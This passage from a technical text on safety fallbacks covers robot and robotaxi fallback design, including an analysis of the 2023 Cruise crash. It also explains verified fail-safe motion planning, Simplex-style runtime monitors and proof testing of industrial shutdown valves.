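Zhong and colleagues tested the system in 600 simulated runs. Collisions occurred in 3% of them, compared with 18% when the robot simply carried out the first proposed movement. Every movement had to pass the shield's collision check or come from the list of fallbacks, so the remaining collisions, about 18 in all, suggest that the model behind these safeguards did not always match even a simulated world. The fallback rate was 8%. Zhong and colleagues rightly insist on reporting this figure together with collisions, because a robot that always stops would be safe but have no use.

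Fallback actions can also be ordered by how much working equipment each one needs. Gao and colleagues mention adjusting the movement, slowing down under control, applying separate brakes and cutting the power. Cutting the power needs the least, so it is a natural last resort, but it may also do the most harm when the robot is a humanoid or an arm with a heavy load. The designer then has to weigh an action that will almost certainly work against one that would do less harm if it worked.

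### Putting down a mug

A fallback can need as much checking as the action it replaces. In a household example from Gao and colleagues, a robot is carrying a mug towards an area it must not enter. The software does not permit the movement, but the robot is still holding the mug. One possible fallback is to put the mug down.

For this, the robot needs a surface that is level, strong enough, large enough and free of hazards such as heat. The arm must be able to reach it without passing through the forbidden area or hitting a person. These are environment assumptions, as defined earlier, and the robot has to check them when it falls back, since a table that was clear a minute ago may now be full of plates.

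If there is no suitable surface for the mug, the robot can hold it still, which requires power and a secure grip, or ask a person to take it, which requires someone nearby. If the designer lists only "put the object down" as a fallback, the robot has no fallback in this situation.

After putting the mug down, the robot has to check that the area is clear, the mug is stable and the original task still makes sense before it proposes another movement. Gao and colleagues also warn that a single sensing, modelling or timing failure can invalidate both the original permission and the fallback. For example, if the camera's position estimate is off by 10 cm, the robot may misjudge the edge of the forbidden area and release the mug beyond the edge of the table.

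### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

In San Francisco in 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, caused serious injury by carrying out a fallback that suits many other situations. Cruise (2024) later released two investigations it had commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel into its dealings with regulators and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent into the technical causes. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined their timelines and drew lessons for safety engineers. He recommends assuming that both reports show Cruise in the best possible light, and parts of Exponent's report are blacked out.

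At about 9:29 p.m., the Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. When it turned green, both drove towards the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, where a pedestrian was crossing against the signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 21.7 mph without braking, carried her on its bonnet and roof, and threw her into the path of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled.

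She landed about 21.5 feet (6.6 metres) in front of the Cruise car, 0.78 seconds before it reached her. Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her only if it had begun braking by the time she landed, and concluded that a human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman puts more blame on the car, which had sped up while she was crossing its lane and braked only a quarter of a second before impact. Exponent and Koopman agree on what happened next.

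| Seconds after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph. The software records a side impact. |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her. |
| 1.78 | The car stops. |
| 1.83 | The car moves off to pull over, dragging her underneath. |
| 3.8 | A wheel slips because her body is resisting the car's movement. |
| 5 | By now, remote staff have a connection to the car. |
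| 5.8 | The software detects that one rear wheel is out of step with the others and orders a stop. |
| 8.8 | The car comes to its final stop. |

It had dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) and reached 7.7 mph (12 km/h).

### Four failures in nine seconds

The car misjudged where it had been hit. It relied on the last positions its sensors had recorded, but its bodywork hid most of the pedestrian from the relevant laser sensors, which detected only her raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car when she was in front of it. Exponent calls this error the root cause of the car's later movement, because identifying the impact as frontal would have triggered an emergency stop and kept the car still.

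The choice to move was a separate failure. Exponent found that the software's trouble recognising her as a pedestrian did not affect this choice, because Cruise's rules treated anything the car hit, other than a vehicle or similarly large object, as a vulnerable person. In effect, the rules had the car drive on after hitting a person at its side. This was safe only if the position estimate was right and the person stayed clear of the car. Even if she had been at its side, she could have fallen against a wheel.

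A map error also contributed. Cruise's pull-over manoeuvre aimed for the outermost lane, where the car already was. But the lane's edge was wrong on the map, so the software did not accept the car's position as a stopping place. With a correct map, the car would presumably have stayed where it was despite the wrong diagnosis.

The car also moved off a twentieth of a second after it stopped, much too soon for a person to look and respond. Remote staff connected while it was still dragging the woman. According to interview notes cited by Koopman, one of them could see and hear what was happening, although Quinn Emanuel could not interview those workers to confirm it. Her feet and lower legs were visible to the left side camera throughout. Koopman argues that a brief wait for remote help would have been justified even if the car held up traffic.

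The stop that ended the dragging came late. The car's software had briefly detected her legs but did not identify or track them, and it ordered the stop because a mismatch between the wheels looked like a fault in the car. Without that stop, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet, according to Koopman's reading of Quinn Emanuel's report.

Exponent describes this as an "immediate stop", but Koopman points out that Cruise's own documents describe a gradual one for that type of fault. The timing supports him. The car took 3 seconds to stop from at most 7.7 mph (3.4 m/s), an average deceleration of at most about 1.1 m/s², compared with about 4.3 m/s² when it braked after the first impact. So even after the software detected a fault that required a stop, it braked gently, as would suit a faulty car, while a person was still underneath.

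These failures need different remedies. Better sensors would improve the diagnosis, but the rule would still depend on it. A pause would have helped even with the wrong diagnosis and the wrong map, if the person looking had a useful view and the authority to keep the car still. A human driver would not have needed to know which side of the car had been hit to decide to stop and check. Exponent notes that an attentive driver would have realised there had been an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

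### The recall and the end of Cruise

In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* explains that the collision detection software chose the car's response to a crash, which in many cases was to pull over and in others to stay still. The defect was that the car could pull over when it should have stayed still. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimated that all 950 units had the defect.

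The remedy was a software update sent over the air. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, recorded that Cruise had installed it in its supervised test vehicles. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the investigation, Cruise stated that a car with the update would have remained stationary on 2 October. That claim concerns one known crash and does not establish how the new software would respond to a different mistake about where a person was.

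Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash* reported Cruise's estimate that, without the update, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If 950 cars each drove 100 miles a day, they would cover 10 million miles in about 15 weeks and 100 million in just under three years. A large fleet would therefore regularly use a fallback meant for crashes that are rare per mile.

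By then California had suspended Cruise's permits to operate without drivers, saying among other things that the company had failed to tell the state about the dragging. Cruise paused operations nationwide. It later confirmed that its chief executive and other senior staff had left, and Koopman reports that it cut 24% of its workforce. By January 2025, according to NHTSA, the company had ceased business and none of its driving software was in use on public roads.

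### Checking each action against each possible error

The crash suggests a practical method for choosing fallbacks. It applies van Lamsweerde's test of supposing each assumption false to every available action:

1. List the facts that the choice of action depends on, such as where people are and whether the steering works.
2. For each fact, suppose that the software has it wrong and has not detected the error.
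3. Write down what each action would then do.
4. Reject any action that a single undetected error could turn into a serious injury, unless every alternative is worse or a separate check would catch the error in time.
5. Repeat the exercise for errors that could share a cause, such as a dirty sensor or an outdated map.

The table applies the first three steps to a robotaxi that has just hit someone and stopped.

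| What the software has wrong | Pull over at once | Stay still | Wait for a remote operator, then move if clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person is under the car, not beside it. | The car drags the person. | The car may rest on the person until rescuers come. | The operator can keep the car still and call rescuers, if a camera shows the person. |
| The car is already at the edge of the road. | It moves for no reason. | No effect. | The operator may notice the mistake. |
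| The crash has damaged the steering. | The car may swerve into someone. | No effect. | The car may still swerve when it moves. |
| The car is on a railway line that is missing from its map. | It may clear the line. | A train may hit it. | It may clear the line too late. |
| The remote connection has failed. | No effect. | Nobody knows that the car needs help. | The car waits until a time limit expires. |

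Pulling over at once fails on the first row because a single wrong estimate can lead the car to drag someone, and nothing else in Cruise's design reliably caught that error. Staying still fails on the fourth row, but a car is on a railway line much less often than it has a pedestrian near its wheels after a collision. Waiting for an operator does best overall, but it needs a time limit and a plan for when nobody answers.

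The fifth step could change the conclusion. An operator who sees only data from the same blocked sensors as the software would add little. In the Cruise crash, a person could have seen the pedestrian's legs in the camera view, which the software had failed to use, so the pause would have been a useful check. For other blind spots, the car might need a separate sensor underneath, or someone on the street to look.

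The table also shows what evidence the car needs before it moves. Cruise's software last identified the pedestrian correctly about 0.3 seconds before the impact and then lost track of her. Losing track of a person is not evidence that the road is clear. Koopman recommends that the car not move until the positions of all pedestrians and other vulnerable people, including anyone under the car, are unambiguous. Under that rule, if the sensors lost a person next to the car, the car would stay stopped until someone had accounted for them.

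### When standing still does harm

"Stay still when unsure" is a good default after a collision, but only if the risk of waiting is low compared with the risk of moving. Suppose, using the invented figures from the previous section, that a car standing in a traffic lane has a 0.0001 chance per minute of being hit by another vehicle, and that a remote operator needs 2 minutes to inspect the scene. Waiting then carries a 0.0002 risk of a second collision. If dragging someone is as bad as a second collision, moving at once is better only if the chance that someone is under the car is below 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000. If dragging is ten times worse, the chance has to be below 1 in 50,000.

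Nobody could reasonably put the chance that low after a car has hit a pedestrian and lost track of her. But if two cars have scraped mirrors on a road with no pedestrians in sight, the chance may well be that low, and pulling over could be the better choice.

On a railway line, the calculation favors moving instead. If there is a 20% chance that a train will arrive within the 2 minutes, the car should move even if there is a 1% chance that someone is underneath. A train could also kill the passengers, which strengthens the case for moving. Similar reasoning applies to fire and rising water, because the danger can grow faster than help can arrive.

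Staying still can also prolong an injury. When the Cruise car finally stopped, one of its tyres was on top of at least one of the pedestrian's legs. The emergency crew could see how she was trapped, and they asked the remote staff to keep the car in place until the crew could free her, because moving it could have injured her further. Standing still was the right action for the car, but she wasn't safe until somebody lifted it off her. Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors had called the emergency services. A bystander called them about two minutes after the crash.

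A stopped car can also cause less dramatic harm, such as blocking a street or delaying an ambulance. Koopman suggests that criticism of earlier robotaxis for blocking streets may have encouraged Cruise to have its cars move out of the way quickly. These harms are a reason to get help to the car faster, or to let it move sooner after a minor scrape, but they do not justify moving it before anyone knows where an injured person is.

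For some robots, freezing in place is not measurably safer than retreating, even in routine use. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) compared four fallbacks for a robot working near battery terminals. Retreating and freezing had similar hazard rates, but freezing reduced the share of tasks completed by about 28 to 30 percentage points. The other two fallbacks, which changed the robot's planned movement as little as possible, had hazard rates 9 to 33 percentage points higher than retreating, with no significant gain in completed tasks. Retreating was the best of the four. It isn't a safe option for a car with someone under its wheels, because reversing could injure that person as badly as driving forward.

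A designer can therefore make staying still the default and add a short list of exceptions for hazards such as railway lines, fires and rising water. Each exception needs the same scrutiny as the default. If a map wrongly shows a railway line on an ordinary street, the exception will make the car drive off after a crash, perhaps with a pedestrian still underneath.

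## Proving that a safe fallback always remains available

A fallback is useless if the system can no longer carry it out. A car can brake for a fallen tree 100 metres ahead, but if it is still at full speed 10 metres away, it will hit the tree whatever its software does. The software therefore has to keep the car out of every state from which a collision is unavoidable. Engineers can prove that it does, provided their model of the car and its surroundings is right.

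Before each new action, the system checks that a fallback will still work afterwards. Magdici and Althoff described an early version of this method in *Fail-Safe Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, where the planner always keeps in reserve an emergency manoeuvre that can stop the car without a collision.

### One check before every action

Suppose that a car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a fixed obstacle 30 metres ahead. Its planner chooses an action every 0.5 seconds, so if the car carries on now, it can't start braking until 0.5 seconds later. Its brakes slow it at 6 m/s². To carry on and then stop, it needs

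15 × 0.5 + 15² / (2 × 6) = 7.5 + 18.75 = 26.25 metres.

The gap is 30 metres, so the action passes. Half a second later the gap is 22.5 metres. Carrying on would again need 26.25 metres, so the action fails and the car brakes. It stops in 18.75 metres, 3.75 metres short of the obstacle.

The general procedure has five steps:

1. The planner proposes an action, such as holding its speed or changing lanes.
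2. The software predicts every state that the car could be in after the action.
3. It looks for a fallback that leads from those states to a safe state in finite time, without leaving the permitted states on the way.
4. If it finds one, it stores that fallback and the car carries out the action.
5. If it finds none, the car carries out the fallback stored in the previous round.

Because of the fifth step, a failed search does no harm. Whether the search fails because no new fallback exists or because the computer runs out of time, the car still has the stored one.

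*Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization* (Pek and Althoff, 2021) proves by induction that the car has a working fallback in every round, however long the trip. Induction means showing that a statement holds at the start and that, if it holds in one round, it also holds in the next. At the start, the car is standing still in a safe place, and its fallback is to stay there. Suppose the car has a verified fallback in some round. If the next action passes the check, the car has a new verified fallback. If the action fails, the car follows the old one, which leads all the way to a safe state. The car can return to normal driving later if a new plan passes.

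The proof holds for any planner, even a badly written or random one, provided the system starts with a verified fallback. If a driver switches the system on at motorway speed, the software must find a verified fallback before it takes control, because it has no earlier one to return to.

### The formal definition

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, a review from January 2026, define a valid fallback mathematically. Let *x*ₖ be the state of the vehicle after *k* time steps, and let a policy be a rule that picks an action at each step. A fallback policy is valid if there is a finite number *K* such that

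*x*ₖ ∈ *X*_safe for 0 ≤ *k* ≤ *K*, and *x*ₖ ∈ *X*_MRC for all *k* ≥ *K*.

*X*_safe is the set of permitted states, such as those without a collision. *X*_MRC is the smaller set of states that count as a minimal risk condition. Both sets can change with what Zheng and colleagues call the mode, such as normal driving or driving with a burst tyre, so a fallback that is valid in one mode may be invalid in another.

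Requiring *K* to be finite rules out a car that avoids every collision but never stops driving. The condition on *X*_safe rules out a car that hits a motorcyclist on its way to the shoulder, and the condition "for all *k* ≥ *K*" rules out one that stops on a hill and then rolls away.

To meet the last condition, *X*_MRC has to be control-invariant, meaning that from every state in the set, some available action keeps the vehicle in the set. The definition assumes this, so the designer has to prove it separately. A parked car meets the requirement as long as its brake holds, and so does a drone that has landed. A hovering drone does not, because its battery runs down.

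Both sets and the equations of motion are inputs to the proof, like the environment assumptions W in Jackson and Zave's formula, so if *X*_MRC is badly chosen, a stop on a level crossing can still count as safe.

Zheng and colleagues also define an *inevitable failure set*, the states from which no action can prevent a failure. If the car in the example can only brake, it enters this set when the obstacle is less than 18.75 metres away. If the software detects a fault after that point, no fallback can prevent the failure.

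The software could in principle calculate this set exactly and let the car go anywhere else, but the standard method becomes unworkable once the model has about five variables. Position, heading, speed and steering angle already account for most of those. Designers therefore keep the car within a smaller set of states that they can show to be safe. The car will sometimes fall back when it didn't need to, but within the model it always has a safe fallback.

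### A trusted controller behind an untrusted one

The Simplex architecture, which Seto and colleagues described in 1998, applies this idea by pairing a complex controller that performs well but that nobody has proved safe with one simple enough to verify. A monitor lets the complex controller run until the system nears the edge of the region where the simple one can still keep it safe, then switches to the simple one.

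In *A Safety Fallback Controller for Improved Collision Avoidance*, Genin, Dietrich and colleagues (2023) built a fallback controller for a small autonomous vehicle, drawing on their earlier proofs for aircraft collision avoidance. The vehicle's main planner combined smoothness, progress and distance from obstacles into a single score. Such a planner may reduce the safety margin to make the ride smoother, and sensor noise can then cause a collision. The fallback controller took over only when a limited set of actions could still guarantee avoiding a collision.

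They tested the system in simulation and on a one-fifth-scale vehicle. In stress-test simulations, the fallback significantly reduced the number of collisions. That is good evidence that the switch works, although any remaining collisions must have involved something outside the model, as in Zhong and colleagues' simulations. The small vehicle shows that the method can run on real hardware, but it provides little evidence about the brakes and tyres of a two-tonne car.

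The main advantage of Simplex is that developers can replace the complex controller without repeating the proof. *SanDRA* (2025) uses a large language model as the complex controller. The model makes the driving decisions, and separate software checks them. SanDRA guarantees that a fail-safe solution is always available, as long as other road users behave according to the assumed traffic rules and models.

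When the complex controller learns from experience, it may never learn to avoid mistakes that the fallback keeps correcting, a problem Zheng and colleagues report as "skill degradation". The system then depends on its fallback more often than its designers intended.

### Checking against every legal move

Because other road users move, Pek and Althoff's software calculates the whole area that each one could occupy at each future moment, given the laws of physics and the traffic rules. The car's fail-safe trajectory, the path it would follow in a fallback, must avoid all of these areas.

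The areas grow so quickly that after a few seconds a car in the next lane could be almost anywhere nearby, and nearly any long plan would fail. Pek and Althoff therefore verify only the beginning of the plan and attach a fail-safe trajectory to it at the *time-to-react*, the last moment at which an escape is still certain to exist. In the example above, this moment comes after 0.75 seconds, when the gap has shrunk from 30 to 18.75 metres. Braking that late avoids needless interventions, but it leaves no room for error in the model.

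The trajectory has to end in a state that will stay safe. One way to ensure this is to keep a safe distance from the vehicle in front. If the car travels at speed *v*, brakes at *a* and reacts after *δ* seconds, and the vehicle in front travels at *v*_b and can brake at *a*_b, the distance is

*v*² / 2*a* − *v*_b² / 2*a*_b + *vδ*.

This form applies if the vehicle in front can brake at least as hard as the car. If both travel at 15 m/s and brake at 6 m/s², and the car takes 0.5 seconds to react, the safe distance is 18.75 − 18.75 + 7.5 = 7.5 metres. That is less than the 26.25 metres needed for a fixed obstacle, because the vehicle in front also travels 18.75 metres before it stops.

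But if that vehicle crashes into a stationary queue, it stops almost at once, and the car behind needs nearly the full 26.25 metres. Pek and Althoff accept this risk because the other driver broke the rules, so the automated car would not be accountable. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (2020) calls this standard "legal safety", meaning that the car never causes an accident, whatever others do within the traffic rules. This standard is useful for assigning blame, but the passengers may still be injured.

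A stricter assumption would leave the car unable to drive. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) points out that if every nearby driver might be trying to ram the car, the model will predict a collision every few seconds in dense traffic. A model in which everyone drives like a perfectly obedient robot would miss ordinary mistakes. Allowing every legal move is a reasonable compromise, but it still assumes that other drivers obey the rules. Zheng and colleagues warn that when they don't, the fail-safe manoeuvre may itself provoke a collision. For example, if the car brakes hard, a driver following too closely may hit it.

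Pek and Althoff tried the method on a BMW 7-series, including with random steering and acceleration commands, and measured how often it intervened in recorded city traffic. They concluded that it could greatly reduce accidents without making the car overly cautious. The 2020 work used critical situations recorded in real traffic. According to its abstract, the car carried out only safe trajectories, even with a planner that was unaware of other road users. This strongly supports the claim that safety doesn't depend on the planner, but it is weaker evidence for the assumptions because drivers in a recording can't react to the automated car.

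The check needs a further assumption about road users the sensors can't detect. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) extends the check to hidden areas and uses a fallback braking rate of 4 m/s² as a compromise between comfort and caution. At that rate, the car in the example would need 7.5 + 28.1 = 35.6 metres to stop, so the 30-metre gap would be too short. Gentler braking is more comfortable, but the car has to start it sooner.

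Zheng and colleagues describe newer work on the same problem by Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026). The planner in that newer work guarantees that the car can still brake for someone who may be hidden, without requiring the car to drive as if someone were certainly there.

### Keeping a landing place within reach

Sometimes the normal plan has to change to keep a fallback available. In model predictive control, a computer plans the best actions for the next few seconds, carries out the first one and then plans again. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) have the computer make two plans each time. One pursues the task using a neural network that interprets camera images. The other is a fallback that doesn't use the network and ends in a *recovery region*, where the system can stay safe without it.

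Both plans must begin with the same action. The system's next action is then also the first step of a working fallback, so if the network fails a moment later, the system can continue with the fallback's second step.

In a simulation by Sinha and colleagues, a drone had to fly across a busy road. Its fallback was to land, which was safe on either side but not on the road. The drone first slowed down and kept the near side within reach, then crossed only once it had found a way to reach the far side. A drone that began looking for a fallback only after losing its vision had to crash-land on the road. The simulated drone had a perfect fault detector, so the test supports the planning method but not the fault detection.

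Detection matters because their proof holds only if the monitor never misses a vision fault. Real monitors miss some, so they also derived a limit on how often this happens. The chance that a fault occurs without a timely alarm is at most

*δ* + 1 / (*n* + 1) + *D*,

where *δ* is a tolerance that the designer chooses, *n* is the number of earlier trial runs that contained a fault, and *D* measures how far conditions have changed since those trials. If conditions haven't changed, *D* is zero. A designer who wants a limit of 5% then needs at least 19 trial runs with faults, because 1 / (19 + 1) is already 0.05.

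One test of the fault monitor used a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway. The aircraft's network had learned from 40,000 images of clear mornings, and in heavy rain its errors made the aircraft run off the runway. The fallback was to brake. After 100 runs to set up the monitor, the share of missed faults in 900 test runs stayed within every limit tested. With a limit of 10%, no aircraft left the runway, and over 80% of those that braked would otherwise have failed.

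These are good results for few trials, but the limit depends on *D*, which is hard to bound when conditions change. For example, if the trials included only rain, snow and darkness, nobody knows how large *D* is when smoke drifts over a runway.

Recent research extends this kind of planning to traffic. According to Zheng and colleagues, Geurts and colleagues (2025) proved that a merging car can always find a feasible plan if each plan ends in one of two separate safe sets, behind the other vehicle or ahead of it. This resembles the drone's two landing places. Lin and colleagues (2025) proved a similar result for complex manoeuvres, using a simple feedback controller as the fallback.

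### A valid proof on a wet road

Now suppose that the road in the first example is wet and the car can slow at only 3 m/s². To carry on for half a second and then stop, it needs

7.5 + 15² / (2 × 3) = 7.5 + 37.5 = 45 metres.

The software still assumes 6 m/s², so it calculates 26.25 metres and accepts the 30-metre gap. Half a second later it orders the car to brake, with 22.5 metres left. The car reaches the obstacle at

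√(15² − 2 × 3 × 22.5) = √90 ≈ 9.5 m/s,

or about 34 km/h. The proof was valid, but, as with the robot carrying an unrecorded crate, the assumption about braking was false.

A safety proof covers more conditions if it assumes less about the system. *Safe AI for CPS* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) describes a proof for a car approaching a fixed obstacle, where an unknown disturbance can weaken the brakes by up to a stated amount. The car may accelerate only if it could still stop in time under the worst disturbance. If the brakes nominally provide 6 m/s² and the disturbance can remove up to 3 m/s², the proof also covers a wet road where the brakes provide only 3 m/s².

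This protection makes the car drive more slowly, even on dry days. With a 30-metre gap and the same half-second delay, the dry-road assumption allows up to 16.2 m/s. The wet-road assumption allows only 12 m/s, because at that speed the car travels 6 metres during the delay and 24 metres while braking. Even the wet-road assumption doesn't cover ice. If the car can brake at only 1 m/s² and approaches at 12 m/s, it hits the obstacle at about 9.8 m/s, slightly faster than the car in the earlier wet-road example.

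Some wrong assumptions are more dangerous than others. When an automated car follows another car at the same speed, a wet road that halves the braking of both leaves the safe distance at 7.5 metres, because their stopping distances still cancel. If worn tyres halve the braking of only the automated car, the safe distance rises to 37.5 − 18.75 + 7.5 = 26.25 metres. An engineer reviewing the assumptions should therefore look especially for errors that affect the automated car but not the vehicle in front.

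### Comparing the model with the road

A runtime monitor can check for false assumptions while the system operates. Fulton and Platzer describe ModelPlex, a method for generating monitors from the same formulas engineers used in the proof. A *controller monitor* checks that the verified controller could have given each command. A *model monitor* also compares the observed position and speed with the equations of motion. On the wet road, the controller monitor finds no error because braking was the right command, and only the model monitor can detect that the car is slowing too little.

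It can't detect this while the car travels at a steady 15 m/s, because holding a steady speed doesn't test how much grip is available. Gentle braking at 2 m/s² doesn't help either, since the wet road can provide that much. The difference appears only when the car brakes hard. After half a second of full braking, the model predicts 12 m/s, but the car is still doing 13.5 m/s.

By then the obstacle is 15.4 metres away and the car needs 30.4 metres to stop. Pek and Althoff calculate the time to move sideways by a distance *d* as √(2*d*/*a*), where *a* is the sideways acceleration, plus any steering delay. Swerving doesn't help because moving 3 metres at 3 m/s² takes 1.4 seconds, in which the car travels 19 metres. The alarm is correct but too late for this obstacle. It may still prevent a later collision if the software lowers the braking deceleration it assumes to 3 m/s² and slows the car.

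Monitors are more useful when they can detect a fault before the system needs its full performance. If worn brakes respond weakly even to light pressure, ordinary stops will reveal the problem days in advance. A car could also measure its grip, rather than guess it, by braking hard for a moment on an empty road, though this would startle passengers and the surface might be different 100 metres further on.

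The system also needs a way to respond after an alarm. Fulton and Platzer describe an algorithm that restricts a learning system to proven actions while the model monitor passes, and lifts the restriction when it fails, because the proven actions then have no guarantee either. In a refined version, the system earns a reward for reducing the mismatch between the model and reality, and in experiments this quickly brought it back to conditions that the model covered. Fulton and Platzer acknowledge that the guarantee is lost in the meantime unless the deviation from the model has a known limit. For a car among pedestrians, slowing down is probably better than allowing every action.

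An alternative is to widen the safety margin gradually as uncertainty grows, which avoids abrupt switches. Zheng and colleagues cite a controller by Yun and Azizan (2026) that does this when its sensor readings look unlike its training data. However, if the software underestimates its uncertainty, the margin will be too small and the system will have no warning.

### The last resort

Many systems keep one more action for when every verified option fails, and that action often has no proof. Spieker, Le Large and Lauer (2024), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, describe an example. Their software, an arbitration graph, ranks possible behaviours and tests each one's command until one passes. They added three fallbacks for an automated car:

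- *ContinueLastManeuver* repeats the last planned trajectory, which can bridge a brief failure.
- *FailSafe* follows a trajectory that avoids every position other vehicles could reach.
- *EmergencyStop* brings the car to a halt, and its command skips the test.

The tested layers can work well. In one simulation, Spieker and colleagues deliberately made the rule for starting a lane change too optimistic. Without the test, the car pulled out in front of a fast vehicle and they collided 3.4 seconds later. With the test, the software rejected the lane change, and the car slowed down in its lane until the other vehicle had passed.

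*AutoAgent0*, a driving system from October 2026, has a similar gap. It checks an existing planner's trajectories and, if none is acceptable, uses a vision-language model to suggest a recovery manoeuvre, such as reversing or passing an obstacle. If no manoeuvre passes the check, the car brakes. *AutoAgent0* (2026) states that this braking doesn't have to meet the threshold applied to other trajectories and doesn't carry the same assurance.

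The last resort is exempt because a test is useful only if the software can reject an action that fails it, and rejecting the last resort would leave the car with no command. On the wet road, no action would pass an accurate test once the car was 22.5 metres from the obstacle, but braking would still cut the impact speed from 15 to 9.5 m/s and the energy of the crash by 60%.

It would also be hard to prove that the emergency stop is safe. Spieker and colleagues expect it to run when the assumptions behind the fail-safe trajectory no longer hold, so a proof from the same assumptions would not apply. They require the stop to be simple, deterministic and reliable, and to work without knowledge of the surroundings. It is therefore likely to work when sensors and maps are wrong, but the car may stop on a railway line because it can't use the map to avoid one.

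Without a proof, engineers can collect other evidence by keeping the program short enough for reviewers to read every line and testing it with failed sensors, heavy loads and slippery roads. Zheng and colleagues mention a "Blind Safe Stop" that Jonasson and colleagues (2020) validated for a vehicle that had lost all external positioning. The stop used only wheel-speed and steering sensors. Such tests can show that the stop works with very little equipment, but engineers still need separate evidence that the brakes work.

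*AutoAgent0* reports simulations in which one planner averaged 0.445 collisions per route on its own. Adding the checks, and braking whenever no trajectory passed, reduced this to 0.095, and better object detection reduced it to 0.050. Adding the recovery manoeuvres raised the share of successful routes from 74% to 83.4%, but also raised collisions to 0.145 per route. The untested braking was safer in these simulations than the manoeuvres that had passed the check, probably because a stopped car meets fewer new hazards than one trying to get past an obstacle.

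In *AutoAgent0*, the simulator paused while the language model worked, typically for about 4.2 seconds per recovery request. A real car travelling at 15 m/s would cover 63 metres in that time. The paper states that its results therefore do not show real-time protection, and that a real vehicle would need a separate low-level safety control that runs continuously.

Engineers can also estimate how reliable the last resort has to be. Suppose the verified layers fail once in 10,000 hours, and the operator will accept one harmful emergency stop per million hours. At most 1 in 100 emergency stops may then cause harm. About 300 tests without harm would support that figure with 95% confidence, and running that many is feasible on a test track.

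The 300 tests have to resemble the situations in which the verified layers fail. Stops on a dry, empty track would mostly repeat conditions that the proof already covers. A better sample would come from records of real and simulated failures, including those involving wet roads, blocked sensors and drivers who broke the rules. If the operator later finds that emergency stops happen once in 1,000 hours instead of once in 10,000, 300 tests are no longer enough, because the acceptable limit is then 1 harmful stop in 1,000.

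## Checking the equipment that carries the action out

The proofs in the previous section hold only if the brakes work. Whoever approves a fallback has to check the brakes separately, along with any valve, motor or parachute that the fallback uses and its power supply. Much of this equipment sits idle until an emergency, so it can fail months before it is needed without anyone noticing. For example, a valve that has seized open looks the same as a working valve that is open.

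Engineers in the process industry, which includes chemical plants, refineries and oil platforms, have a standard method for this problem. It comes from IEC 61508, an international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems in any industry, and IEC 61511, its counterpart for the process industry.

### Tracing what a handler needs

An engineer has to know what a handler depends on before estimating how often it fails. Lundteigen (2026), in *Reliability and Safety Analysis*, recommends a simple diagram that shows the devices in the order they act, along with their power and air supplies. In a plant, the controller usually switches a solenoid valve, a small electrically operated valve that lets compressed air into or out of an actuator, and the actuator turns the main valve. Closing one valve can therefore depend on a controller, a cable, an electrical supply, an air compressor and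 a length of tubing.

An engineer can trace these needs in four steps:

1. Start from the physical result, such as a closed valve, and work back to the controller.
2. For each device on the way, write down what it needs in order to work.
3. Follow each supply back to its source, such as a battery, a fuse or a compressor.
4. Suppose that each source has failed, and ask whether that failure would trigger the fallback and disable the handler at the same time.

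The table gives some typical results.

| Handler | What it needs | A fault that could trigger the fallback and disable it |
|---|---|---|
| Air-driven valve that needs pressure to close | Compressed air, a working solenoid valve, a clean seat | A site power cut stops both the control system and the compressor. |
| Electrically operated car brakes | Power, a control unit, tyre grip | A failing battery shuts down the driving computer and weakens the brakes. |
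| Drone motors, for a powered landing | Battery, motor controllers, motion sensors | The faulty sensor that calls for a landing is also the one that steers it. |
| Drone parachute | Power for the release, a sound cord, enough height | A short circuit cuts power to the navigation and the release. |

The condition that calls for a fallback action can also stop the equipment from carrying it out, as oil and gas operators have found. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six installations. On one of them, all ten emergency valves on the pipelines up to the platform closed normally when the pipeline was under pressure, but not when the pressure was low, because of damaged gaskets and springs. Low pressure can mean that a pipe has burst, and it was one of the conditions in which the valves had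 to close. All ten would have passed a routine test at normal pressure.

### Failures that stay hidden

The standards call a failure dangerous if it stops a device from performing its safety action. Whether a fault is dangerous therefore depends on the device's job. For example, failure to close is dangerous in a valve that must shut off flow into a tank, but not in one that must open in an emergency. A failure is undetected if neither automatic diagnostics nor normal operation reveals it. A *dangerous undetected failure* is both, so it stays hidden until someone tests the device or an emergency occurs.

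Designers can make some of these failures less harmful. If the controller continuously monitors the cable to the valve, a break raises an alarm and the crew can repair the cable within hours. With the spring-closed valve described earlier, the break itself shuts the inlet.

Plants find the remaining faults with *proof tests*, which exercise the safety function at regular intervals so that the crew can repair whatever has failed. On the tank, a good proof test would trigger the level switch, time how long the valve takes to shut fully, and check for leaks.

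It is important to time how long a valve takes to close. Among 266 dangerous undetected failures of shutdown valves, Hauge and colleagues counted 153 valves that closed too slowly, 13 that leaked, 97 that failed to close and three that failed to open. A tester who didn't time the valves could have passed more than half of them. The valve slowed by sludge in the earlier tank example would also have passed.

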